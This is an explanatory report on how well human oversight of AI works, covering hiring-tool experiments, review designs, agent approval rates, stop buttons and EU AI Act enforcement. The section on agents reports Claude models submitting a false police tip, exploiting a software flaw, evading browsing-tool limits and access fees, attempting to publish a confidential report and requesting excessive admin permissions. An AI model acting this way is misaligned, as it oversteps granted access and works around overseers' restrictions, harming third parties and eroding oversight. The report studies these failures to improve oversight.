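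Between June and August 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one person from each pair to hire or lend to. The researchers randomly assigned 460 of them to decide alone, 474 to see the fair AI's grades and 477 to see the generic AI's. They told the generic AI group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate. The professionals stated their own preferences before making any choices, and they earned more if the person they chose did well.

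The warning did not lead the professionals to correct the generic AI, which they followed as readily as others followed the fair one. Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women, but their nationality bias remained. With the generic AI, they favoured men and also discriminated against Italians.

This happened even though the professionals followed neither AI closely. When one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. The generic AI still changed which gender was at a disadvantage, although an auditor who saw them reject its favourite in about 45 per cent of such pairs might conclude that they were exercising independent judgement. A high override rate therefore does not prove that oversight is effective, because reviewers can override a tool often without correcting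 its particular bias.

The professionals' own preferences also affected their choices. Fifty-one per cent said they preferred men and 60 per cent said they preferred Germans. Germans and Italians each tended to favour applicants of their own nationality. People who stated a preference for one group were more likely to choose its members, and this effect was about equally strong with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI. The AI's grades and the person's preferences seem to have influenced choices independently, so the fair AI neither removed the overseers' prejudices nor increased their effect.

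Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people followed the generic AI more often when it agreed with them. This is consistent with people's own preferences and the AI's recommendations having separate effects that add up. Someone who already prefers men will often choose the man the AI recommends, even if they give the AI no extra weight for sharing that preference. The researchers describe the result as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Most of the professionals would have earned more by following either AI completely than they did by making their own decisions.

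That payment rule also makes the experiment a hard test of oversight. The generic hiring AI predicted performance correctly in 91 per cent of cases and the fair one in 85 per cent, though the researchers warn that they did not check either on a separate set of applicants. A professional who ignored gender out of fairness might therefore have expected to earn less. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the experiment gave overseers a reason not to have fitting intentions. Real employers may give recruiters the same reason when they judge them only by how well new staff perform.

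The choices were simpler than real hiring, because the job was only five minutes of adding numbers and participants did not have to face the applicants they rejected. But the participants were professionals, 55 per cent of whom often used decision-support systems at work, and real money depended on their choices. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), which summarises the experiment, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination.

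Interviews with 13 of the participants help explain the results. The interviewees saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They believed they could judge an applicant's individual situation better than the AI, but rarely learned whether their decisions, or the AI's, had turned out well. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

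## Ways to make review more effective

An employer can change what the recruiter sees and does, or the conditions the recruiter works in. By the error formula, either kind of change reduces errors only if the extra wrong outputs the recruiter catches outnumber the extra right outputs the recruiter wrongly overrides. Several popular remedies increase both. Most of the trials used short tasks and members of the public, so they are better evidence of how a remedy works than of how much it would help in a real workplace.

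### Judging before seeing the output

The recruiter could read the application and record "interview" or "reject" before seeing the tool's recommendation. This should reduce *anchoring*, the tendency to start from the first answer one sees and adjust it too little.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people to judge three criminal cases from witness statements. A supposed AI system gave the wrong assessment in the last case. Of the people who judged that case before seeing the assessment, 66 per cent were right, compared with 37 per cent of those who judged it afterwards. But the first group then saw the wrong assessment too, and had to confirm or change it. At that step, only 43 per cent of them were right, against 34 per cent of the other group, a difference that chance could explain. The advantage also disappeared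 in a second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases.

In the first experiment, only 25 of the 150 people accepted the wrong assessment outright, but another 67 shifted to a "medium" probability of guilt. An employer that asks for a first judgement should therefore keep it and not let the recruiter quietly replace it. Agudo and colleagues suggest that a third party should settle disagreements between the person and the AI.

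Experienced professionals may stick more firmly to their first answer. *Who Goes First?* (2022) reports an experiment in which 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each X-ray. The eight who recorded their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's later changed only 70 of 10,560 answers. The table covers the findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least.

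| | Saw the AI's answer first | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |

Judging each case before seeing the AI's answer led reviewers to make fewer errors when the AI was wrong but more when it was right. On these figures, judging first would reduce total errors only if the AI were wrong in more than a third of cases, and the AI in the experiment was wrong in about 6 per cent. The experiment was too small to establish such slight differences, but the error formula predicts this trade-off.

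The radiologists in both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, because everyone had to examine the X-ray. A recruiter who now confirms rejections at a glance would need far more time, because judging first means reading the application.

Making a first judgement before seeing the AI's advice also lets people register doubt. In one study in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants declined to answer about 35 per cent of the time without AI advice and 1 per cent of the time with it. A recruiter who can mark an application "unsure" is more likely to do so before seeing the AI's score.

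Even a first judgement may not be fully independent. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people who had worked with a biased AI repeated its mistakes when they later worked without it. A recruiter who has used the same hiring tool for two years may have learned to rate candidates the way it does.

### Prompts that force reflection

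*Cognitive forcing functions* are steps that interrupt quick, habitual judgement, such as having people make their own judgement before they see the AI's advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this step and two others: a 30-second wait before the advice appeared, and a button that people had to press to see it. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time.

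| Right ingredient chosen | No AI | Advice shown at once, with an explanation | Advice with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Across all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing steps more than tripled the share of AI errors that people avoided, though people without AI still did much better on the meals the AI got wrong. The three steps did not differ significantly from one another, and they did not significantly improve the overall result, which implies people also rejected more good advice. The averages suggest that accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72 to 67 per cent. If people's accuracy with right and wrong advice stayed the same but the AI were wrong only 5 per cent of the time, they would choose the right ingredient in about 69 per cent of cases without a forcing step and 65 per cent with one.

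Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and they tended to like a design less if they performed better with it when the AI was wrong. People who enjoy mental effort benefited more on average, so an employer should not expect the same gain from every recruiter. A 30-second wait would also add about 83 hours to the review of 10,000 applications, and recruiters might not spend that time reading.

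Later research disagrees about how well cognitive forcing works for other tasks. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists it among the methods with a positive influence. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants, in which three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations. *Who Does What?* cites work in which such steps made automation bias worse, and mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians.

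A plausible reason is habit. A recruiter may stop to think the tenth time they see the prompt "Have you considered the alternatives?", but will probably click it away by the thousandth. Prompts should therefore be rare and require information the recruiter can find only in the application, such as the most relevant job the applicant has held.

### Explanations and displays of uncertainty

Explanations often make reviewers less likely to spot faulty reasoning, the opposite of their purpose, because people take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence without checking what it says. *Who Does What?* cites evidence that explanations lead users to overestimate how accurate a language model's answers are. According to Vicente and Matute, Vaccaro and colleagues analyzed 106 experiments and found that explanations made no significant difference to the joint performance of people and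 AI.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) may help explain the mixed results. It proposes that reviewers weigh the effort of checking the AI's answer against the benefit. In five studies with 731 participants, which *AI Watchdog* summarises, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone.

A hiring tool gives a useful explanation when it reports "no forklift licence found" and links to the part of the CV that lists licences, because the recruiter can check this in ten seconds. "Limited leadership potential" is not a useful explanation, because the recruiter would have to assess the whole application to check it, and the confident wording discourages them from doing so.

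The tool could also withhold its recommendation. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes "evaluative AI", which presents evidence for and against the option a person is considering. The tool would list the parts of a CV that match the job and those that do not, and the recruiter would decide. A recommendation would no longer anchor the recruiter's judgment, but the tool would still determine what counts as evidence, and the recruiter would lose the speed that made the tool attractive.

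Reviewers can use a display of the AI's uncertainty to decide which outputs deserve more attention. Buçinca and colleagues showed some participants the AI's confidence whenever it was low, and found no significant difference from explanations alone. But in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, cues about the reliability of ChatGPT's recommendations did help physicians, perhaps by giving them a reason to examine some recommendations more closely than others.

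A confidence figure is useful only if it is *calibrated*, meaning that recommendations with a confidence of 80 per cent turn out right about 80 per cent of the time. The provider of a medical tool can test this against later diagnoses. The provider of a hiring tool has no record of how rejected applicants would have performed, and can at best compare the tool's recommendations with careful human assessments.

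### Sending only doubtful cases to people

With *selective referral*, the tool handles clear cases and a person decides the doubtful ones. In the earlier calculation, the more accurate hiring tool wrongly recommends rejecting 500 of 10,000 applicants, and the recruiter overrides 40 per cent of wrong recommendations and 3 per cent of right ones. Suppose the 1,000 recommendations the tool is least certain about include 300 of the 500 errors.

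| Applications reviewed | Wrong recommendations among them | Errors removed | Errors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 most doubtful | 300 | 120 | 21 |
| The other 9,000 | 200 | 80 | 264 |
| All 10,000 | 500 | 200 | 285 |

Reviewing only the doubtful tenth of cases would leave 401 errors, compared with 585 after full review and 500 with no review. It would also take a tenth of the time of full review. The recruiter's overrides are usually right in the doubtful group, because errors are common there, but mostly wrong elsewhere.

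The result depends on how well the tool's confidence tracks its accuracy. If the two were unrelated, the selected tenth would contain only about 50 errors, and the recruiter would remove 20 errors and add about 29. Selective referral is also weakest against systematic errors. A tool that has learned an employer's past bias may reject women with complete confidence, and no recruiter would then see their applications. Recruiters therefore also need to review a random sample of the confident rejections.

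Full review also finds 80 suitable applicants whom selective referral misses, but it adds 264 pointless interviews. An employer that considers a wrong rejection more than 3.3 times as bad as a pointless interview would still prefer full review, if it had the time.

### Caseload limits and independent second readers

None of these changes to the task works if the recruiter has no time to read. Most of the evidence for a caseload limit is indirect. For example, Rosbach and colleagues observed greater reliance on AI under time pressure. If a careful reading takes three minutes, the limit should be 20 applications an hour, and the employer should also limit how many hours a day a recruiter reviews applications.

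A limit can't guarantee attention. *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* (McClune, 2026) describes a 404 Media report that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for having AI do the grading. An overloaded recruiter could likewise paste CVs into a chatbot, and one AI system would then be checking another without the employer's knowledge.

The employer should hide the first reader's answer from the second reader to keep the second reader independent. It must also decide what happens when the two disagree. Suppose both readers have the override rates used above and make their mistakes independently.

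| Errors after review | Weaker tool (2,000 before) | Better tool (500 before) |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | 1,440 | 585 |
| Two readers, either of whom can override | 1,193 | 741 |
| Two readers, who must both agree to override | 1,687 | 429 |

If either reader can override the tool, the pair corrects more wrong rejections than one reader would, but it also overturns almost twice as many correct ones. With the better tool, this increases the total number of errors. If both readers must agree to override, they overturn almost no correct rejections, but they also correct only 80 of the 500 wrong ones. The choice of rule should therefore depend on how often the tool errs and which mistake does more harm.

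In practice, a second reader will help less than these figures suggest, because an application that confuses one recruiter often confuses another. Seeing the same score before they read may also lead both to the same mistake. Hiding the score from at least one of them adds no work. Reading every application twice would double the hours, so it makes more sense to use the second reader only where the first disagrees with the tool.

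### Planted errors and training

Airport security services use planted errors because real threats are rare. Software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' luggage and gives screeners immediate feedback on whether they noticed them. This keeps screeners looking for weapons they might otherwise not see for years, and lets managers see which ones each screener misses.

The employer could do the same with invented applicants who meet every requirement but whom the tool recommends rejecting. Reading 50 such applications at three minutes each would take about two and a half hours. If the recruiter kept 20 of the applicants, the estimate of h would be 40 per cent, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The recruiter would also get some feedback.

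Using invented applicants largely avoids the danger that led AESIA to reject planted errors in live use, if the software removes these applicants before anyone sends letters or invitations. Changing a real applicant's recommendation would not be acceptable.

Planted errors test only for mistakes the employer has thought of, and invented CVs may be easier to judge than real ones. Planting errors also makes them more common, so the recruiter may become more suspicious and override more correct recommendations. The employer should therefore have an expert check a sample of real overrides as well.

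Training in automation bias is cheaper, but the evidence that it works is mixed. Vicente and Matute had 175 students classify tissue samples with an AI that was always wrong about one type of sample. They told one group beforehand that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told another that 80 per cent were correct, and told a third nothing about its accuracy. The groups misclassified 13, 20 and 29 per cent of the samples of that type, respectively. Only the difference between the first and third groups was statistically clear, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase.

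The warning did not visibly reduce accuracy on the other samples. But the uninformed students estimated the AI's error rate at 22 per cent, close to the true figure of 17 per cent, so a belief that it was infallible does not explain why they followed it. In another of the paper's experiments, people who received a general warning still made more errors than people who worked without AI. In the Joint Research Centre's hiring experiment, the warning did not lead professionals to correct the biased AI.

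The manual should give the tool's error rate, not its success rate, and name the kinds of application it gets wrong. A recruiter can act more easily on a warning that the tool often misreads scanned CVs than on a general warning about automation bias. AESIA recommends testing what people have learned, and its insulin-pump example emphasises training when a new version is introduced. Without that training, a recruiter may keep looking for the old version's faults when the new one has different faults.

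### Protecting people who override

The recruiter also needs to be able to disagree without being penalised. McClune argues that systems penalise the person whom the EU Act is meant to empower. This is an opinion piece without data on overrides, but the Polish clerks' fear of their supervisors supports the argument, as does the unwillingness of the professionals in the European hiring experiment to challenge their employers' guidelines.

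The simplest remedy is to make overriding the AI as easy as confirming its recommendation. If an override requires a written reason, a confirmation should too, or neither should. The employer can also forbid managers to use override counts in appraisals, and give the recruiter someone other than the hiring manager to turn to. Even a modest reward for being right may help. In the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, paying people for correct answers made them more likely to override AI advice and more accurate.

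Rewarding overrides themselves would be a mistake, because a recruiter could then earn a bonus by rejecting recommendations at random. Rewarding accuracy requires somebody to establish what the right decision was, which in hiring means paying an expert to reread a sample of applications. A recruiter who can't be criticised for any override could also use overrides to keep friends' applications, so the employer needs to check the quality of recruiters' overrides without punishing them for how many they make.

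### A package for the hiring case

The employer could combine several of these measures. The recruiter reads each selected application without seeing the score and records a judgement before the tool's recommendation appears. If the two differ, a second recruiter reads the application without seeing either answer and decides. The employer also plants 50 invented applicants, limits each recruiter to 20 applications an hour and five hours of review a day, and gives everyone four hours of training on this tool.

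The selected tenth consists of the 900 most doubtful applications and 100 picked at random from the rest. With the figures assumed above, the random sample should contain two or three wrong rejections. If it contained ten, the employer would know that the tool was often wrong when confident, and should stop relying on the tool to choose cases for review.

The estimate below assumes that the recruiter disagrees with the tool in a fifth of cases. It also assumes that Article 22 of the GDPR permits the employer to reject some applicants automatically, and it includes time for a human to review those rejections on request. As before, 5 per cent of these applicants ask for a review, and each review takes 20 minutes.

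| Hours of work | All 10,000 applications | A selected 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| First reading, three minutes each | 500 | 50 |
| Second reading of disagreements | 100 | 10 |
| Planted applications | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Training (12 recruiters or 2) | 48 | 8 |
| Reviews on request | 0 | 150 |
| Total | about 650 | about 220 |

Full review would take twelve recruiters two weeks. Reviewing the selected tenth would take two recruiters the same two weeks, plus 150 hours for applicants who ask for a review. Together, this is a third of the hours needed for full review, and about 50 hours more than having one person glance at every file for a minute. Most of the hours go to people who have a reason to think something went wrong.

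Having a person read only the selected tenth of applications conflicts with AESIA's non-binding advice that a person should usually validate every action in high-risk uses. It also means that no one reads the other 9,000 applications unless the applicants ask. The trials tested these measures one at a time or in small combinations, so the employer should try the full set on one vacancy and compare the results with careful reading of a random sample before relying on the savings.

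### Oversight by institutions

Green thinks such improvements start in the wrong place. After surveying 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, Green argued that people generally cannot do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies make matters worse by legitimizing flawed systems. An agency can answer every objection to a tool by pointing out that a person has the final say, and when the tool fails, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

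Green proposes that before an agency adopts a system, it should have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and produce evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then examine the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. For example, a city council that wanted to use a tool to screen job applicants would have to test recruiters with it and show how many of its wrong rejections they caught.

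Testing before adoption would have exposed weak arrangements such as the one in Poland's job centres much earlier, since a trial with a few dozen clerks could have shown that they had no time to disagree. However, a test covers only the tool and staff at the time, and both change. Public approval makes sense for a council, but a private employer has no electorate. The employer could still run the test and show the results to workers' representatives.

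*Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) proposes keeping human overseers but designing the institution on the assumption that some will be incompetent or have bad incentives. Democracies do this with officials through limited terms, collective decisions, duties to give reasons, and courts that can overrule them. In hiring, this could mean rotating recruiters, having two people decide contested cases, requiring reasons that an applicant can challenge, and letting someone outside the department inspect the record. Unlike a better screen, these safeguards deal with biased recruiters as well as inattentive ones. However, they take time, and a rotating recruiter has less opportunity to learn the tool's faults.

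Defenders of individual review can reply that no institution can foresee every case. A test may show that a tool works well for 10,000 typical applicants without showing how it will treat someone who spent six years caring for a parent and ran a charity from home. A person who reads that application can understand it. Reviewers can also respond to faults that arise after launch and that no approval procedure would have caught, as the child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County did.

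Another argument for review is that people should get a hearing before someone turns them down. This is a strong argument, but it supports less of current practice than it seems to. A recruiter who reads a CV for three minutes without contacting the applicant has not given them a hearing, and the applicant may never learn that anyone looked. A review on request comes much closer to a hearing if the applicant can explain a career break, for example, and the reviewer has 20 minutes and the power to reverse the rejection.

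The reply therefore justifies keeping reviewers, but it doesn't answer Green's main objection. A recruiter who can spot an unusual applicant the tool wrongly rejected cannot make up for a tool that misjudges a whole group. The employer shouldn't count that recruiter as a reason to buy the tool until a test has shown which errors the recruiter catches.

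## Systems faster or more capable than their overseers

The recruiter in the hiring case judges recommendations one applicant at a time. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a database, so its overseer has far more to judge. Suppose the employer's agent opens each application, looks up references, updates a database, writes a reply and sends it. With 10,000 applicants, that makes 50,000 actions. Approving each one in ten seconds would take about 139 hours, and most of the actions would be too trivial to hold anyone's attention.

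### How people approve an agent's requests

Some of the most detailed usage figures are for Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic that writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. By default, it originally asked for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

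Users approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. Stronger evidence comes from a controlled test in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

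The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer protecting real files. Those who reached 50 requests may also have been quicker and less careful from the start, in which case fatigue explains only part of the decline.

An automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the same dangerous commands. It let 116 through, and the testers refused six of those. Adding a person to the check would therefore have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. Anthropic published these figures to justify making the check the default on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. The announcement does not give the false-override rate, which is the share of safe commands that the testers and the check each refused.

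Many users had already stopped approving every step. Sixty-two per cent had at some point bypassed the requests or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. An earlier Anthropic study, summarised in Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, found that experienced users approve fewer actions manually and interrupt more. According to the wiki jc-aiwiki, full automatic approval rose from 20 per cent of sessions among new users to over 40 per cent among experienced ones, and the interruption rate rose from 5 to about 9 per cent. These users had moved from in the loop to on the loop. Their interruptions show that they were still watching, but the interruption rate does not measure what share of the agent's mistakes they stopped in time.

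People seem to review plans more closely than single requests. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 per cent of single requests. A rejected plan isn't necessarily a caught error, since the user may just want something else. Still, an employer could have its recruiter approve a one-page plan that states whom the agent will reject, on what grounds and what it will send them. The recruiter would then individually approve only the actions that are hard to reverse. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

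### Mistakes that surface months later

An agent can also do something that nobody planned. In July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and on 18 July the model filled in the form there, indicating that it might have information about a killing.

The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). Anthropic itself did not notice for more than two months (Mitchell, *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026). Anthropic's oversight did nothing to limit the damage, which was small because the tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached investigators.

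Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of unintended action by Claude: submitting sensitive forms, exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and using link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own browsing tool. Anthropic judges that the cases identified so far had minimal real-world impact.

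The volume of records helps explain such delays. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity after finding in August an incident from January. A first automatic scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. A person who spent one minute on each flagged transcript would need more than 70 years of full-time work. At this scale, people can design the search and examine what it finds, but they depend on an AI system to read the transcripts. An employer would have far fewer records but might have nobody assigned to search them.

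### What a stop button can undo

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU Act requires that overseers be able to bring a high-risk system to a halt in a safe state, and the Korean notice suggests an emergency stop. Both functions can prevent only actions the system has not yet taken. If the hiring agent sends one rejection per second, it finishes all 10,000 in under three hours. A recruiter who stops it after one hour spares 6,400 applicants but must find another remedy for the 3,600 already rejected. In the Philadelphia case, a stop button would have been useless by October because the model had submitted its one form in July.

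| What the system is doing | Effect of stopping it | What the overseer also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sending wrong rejections | Prevents the rest | A list of those already sent, and the power to reopen them |
| Publishing confidential applications online | Prevents further publication but does not retrieve copies | A check before publication |
| Moving applicants' records to a new database | May leave some records lost or duplicated | A way to finish or reverse the move |
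| Controlling a patient's insulin | May leave the patient without insulin | Another way to give it |

In the last two rows, stopping can itself cause harm, so the provider has to decide in advance what a safe state is. The system may need to finish the current step, return to the previous one or hand the task to a person. Handing it over works only if someone who can do the task is available.

When an action cannot be reversed, a check beforehand is much more useful than a stop button. Claude once failed to upload a report to one of Anthropic's internal drives and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automatic check blocked the attempt and prompted the user for a decision. Stopping Claude a minute after publication would not have made the report confidential again.

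Overseers should also be able to stop an agent without relying on it to follow instructions. Anthropic classes most of the behaviour in its October report as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. An employer that wants to pause its hiring agent would be safer cutting off the agent's access to email and the database than telling it to stop.

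### Agents in the Commission's draft and the ethics advice

The general part of the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification, published in May 2026, does not mention agents. An agent can be high-risk because the Act's definition of an AI system covers "varying levels of autonomy", but its classification depends on its intended purpose, as with any other system, not its autonomy. The Commission would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if the provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, especially where those uses are feasible and foreseeable.

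The employer might use a general office agent to screen its applicants. If the vendor advertises the agent for any office task, the agent is high-risk on this reading, and the vendor must design it for human oversight from 2 December 2027. If the vendor clearly excludes hiring but the employer uses the agent for hiring anyway, the employer has changed the intended purpose and may take on the provider's duties under Article 25(1). Those duties include building oversight into a system the employer did not develop, which few employers could do.

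Classifying AI systems by purpose can miss agents whose capabilities make them dangerous. Annex III does not list maintaining a shop's website, for example, but an agent doing that job might delete every customer's order. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* is a joint statement of 16 November 2026 by two groups that advise the Commission, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors. They argue that traditional guard rails no longer suffice, and recommend stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse, while allowing lower-risk applications to progress faster.

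The statement is non-binding advice. The two groups also want Europe to evaluate AI systems independently of their developers, report incidents and learn from near misses. The false tip was a near miss, and the public knows about it because the company that caused it chose to publish a report. The call for stronger human oversight is harder to put into practice. If it led to more permission requests, the Claude Code test suggests that people would catch few additional errors.

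### When the overseer knows less than the system

A recruiter can check a CV and see that a screening tool has missed a licence. Someone who oversees a more capable system may be unable to follow its reasoning, and then can only compare its answer with their own. Suppose the system gives the right yes-or-no answer in 99 per cent of cases, and the overseer, judging independently, is right in 90 per cent. In 10,000 cases, the overseer disagrees with 90 of the system's 100 wrong answers and with 990 of its 9,900 right ones. The system is therefore wrong in only 90 of the 1,080 disagreements, or about 8 per cent.

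Such a disagreement is a poor reason to override the system but a good reason to check the case again, since an error is now eight times as likely as before. As with selective referral, disagreement is stronger evidence of an error in the kinds of case the system often gets wrong, so an overseer who knows those cases can be useful even if the system is more accurate on average.

An overseer can check some things without following the system's reasoning. One is whether the system serves the right purpose. A tool that accurately predicts which applicants resemble past staff is no use to an employer that wants to hire different people. The overseer can also check the inputs against the facts, for example by making sure the software has read every page of a CV.

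Authority is often easy to check too. When Claude was asked to set up read-only access to billing data at Anthropic, it chose a role with full administrative control. The automatic check caught this, but a person could also have caught it by comparing the permission with the request. Finally, the overseer can check the effects on the people concerned by comparing results across groups and listening to complaints.

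These checks will miss a subtle mistake when the system answers the right question from the right inputs. Finding such a mistake requires later results or an independent test. Some disagreements can't be settled by a more accurate prediction, such as whether a career break should count against an applicant, which the employer has to decide and defend.

Overseers also need to see what the system left out. *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), by the educational institute DG Humana, imagines a housing clerk with 40 minutes to check a ranked list of 200 applicants, each with a one-line reason. That is 12 seconds per name, but more time would not show the clerk what the ranking had left out. DG Humana uses the example to ask whose agency the two advisory groups want to protect, because the applicants have no way to speak to the clerk. Letting them do so could help catch errors,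 since an applicant who knows nothing about the model may still be the first to see that it has the wrong income or family size.

### Do reviewers lose the skill they need?

A person who takes over from a stopped system, or who disagrees with a running one, has to be able to do the work without it. The best-known evidence that routine use of AI can weaken this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI software can mark suspicious growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

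*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI. According to Sánchez, 19 experienced doctors performed these 1,443 examinations. The detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) before the introduction to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648) after it, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

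The study was not randomised, so differences in the patients, the season or a longer trend could explain part of the drop. The rate fell in all four centres, but by very different amounts, according to The Hospitalist. The doctors found cancer in 6 examinations before the introduction and 8 after it, too few to show whether the introduction affected cancer detection.

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. They measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

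| Norwegian doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth were 0.93 times their earlier level, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12, so a modest decline is possible. The less experienced doctors had worked for many more months by the last phase, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. Three of them also performed only 14 to 25 examinations in that phase. Pedersen and colleagues see the same problem in a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which also found no decline in performance in examinations without AI.

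The Norwegian trial tested doctors after the software was removed, while the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients, so the trial is not a straightforward replication. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once people work alone again. That would be reassuring for a hospital that gives up its software, but less so for oversight, because an overseer who must step in when a system fails has usually been relying on it until that moment, much like the Polish doctors.

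Neither study measured how well doctors notice the software's mistakes while it is running, and skill at reading CVs may not fade in the same way as skill at spotting growths. An employer could check by having the recruiter read 20 applications a week without the tool and having a colleague occasionally judge the same ones, which would show whether the recruiter's judgement was getting worse. At three minutes per application, the reading would take the recruiter an hour a week and would also keep them in practice.

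## How oversight is checked and who is liable when it fails

Authorities judge the oversight of a hiring tool from manuals, training certificates, logs and complaints, and rarely watch recruiters at work. They can easily confirm from these records that an employer assigned someone to oversee the tool, but neither EU nor Korean law requires figures on how many of the tool's errors that person catches.

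### What an EU inspector would find

Suppose a software company starts selling its hiring tool in January 2028, and a rejected applicant complains in March. Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone who suspects a breach complain to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The authority can demand the tool's technical documentation, which the company must keep for ten years. This documentation must include an assessment of the oversight measures the tool needs under Article 14.

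The inspector may be the first outsider to read the provider's documentation. For most Annex III systems, including hiring tools, Article 43 requires the provider to carry out the *conformity assessment* itself. The provider checks its own quality management, compares its documentation with the Act's requirements and signs a declaration that the tool complies. Independent bodies assess only some biometric systems, mainly those whose providers have not fully applied harmonised standards. Self-assessment is cheap, and the provider knows its tool best, but nobody outside the company checks before the sale whether recruiters can interpret the tool's scores.

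A provider that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1, but the presumption begins only when the Commission publishes a reference to the finished standard in the Official Journal. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Commission must now also request unified standards, so that companies can follow one set for both the AI Act and existing product law.

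The content of the oversight standard matters more than its date. The standard could require a trial in which users must spot a certain share of wrong outputs, and an inspector could then ask for the result. If it requires only a documented procedure for choosing oversight measures, the document the inspector receives won't show whether users can spot wrong outputs.

The inspector can also ask for logs. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) describes these logs as evidence that claimants previously lacked. But Article 12 lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must identify the people who verified each match. A hiring tool's log might record the score and the rejection but not whether the recruiter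 opened the application. If the applicant complains after seven months, the employer may already have deleted the log.

If the documents are not enough, a body that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality authority, can ask the market surveillance authority to have the system tested. The inspector would learn much more from a test than from the company's declaration. According to Orrick, the Commission's AI Office alone supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms. The Omnibus also clarified the Office's powers to inspect remotely and on site.

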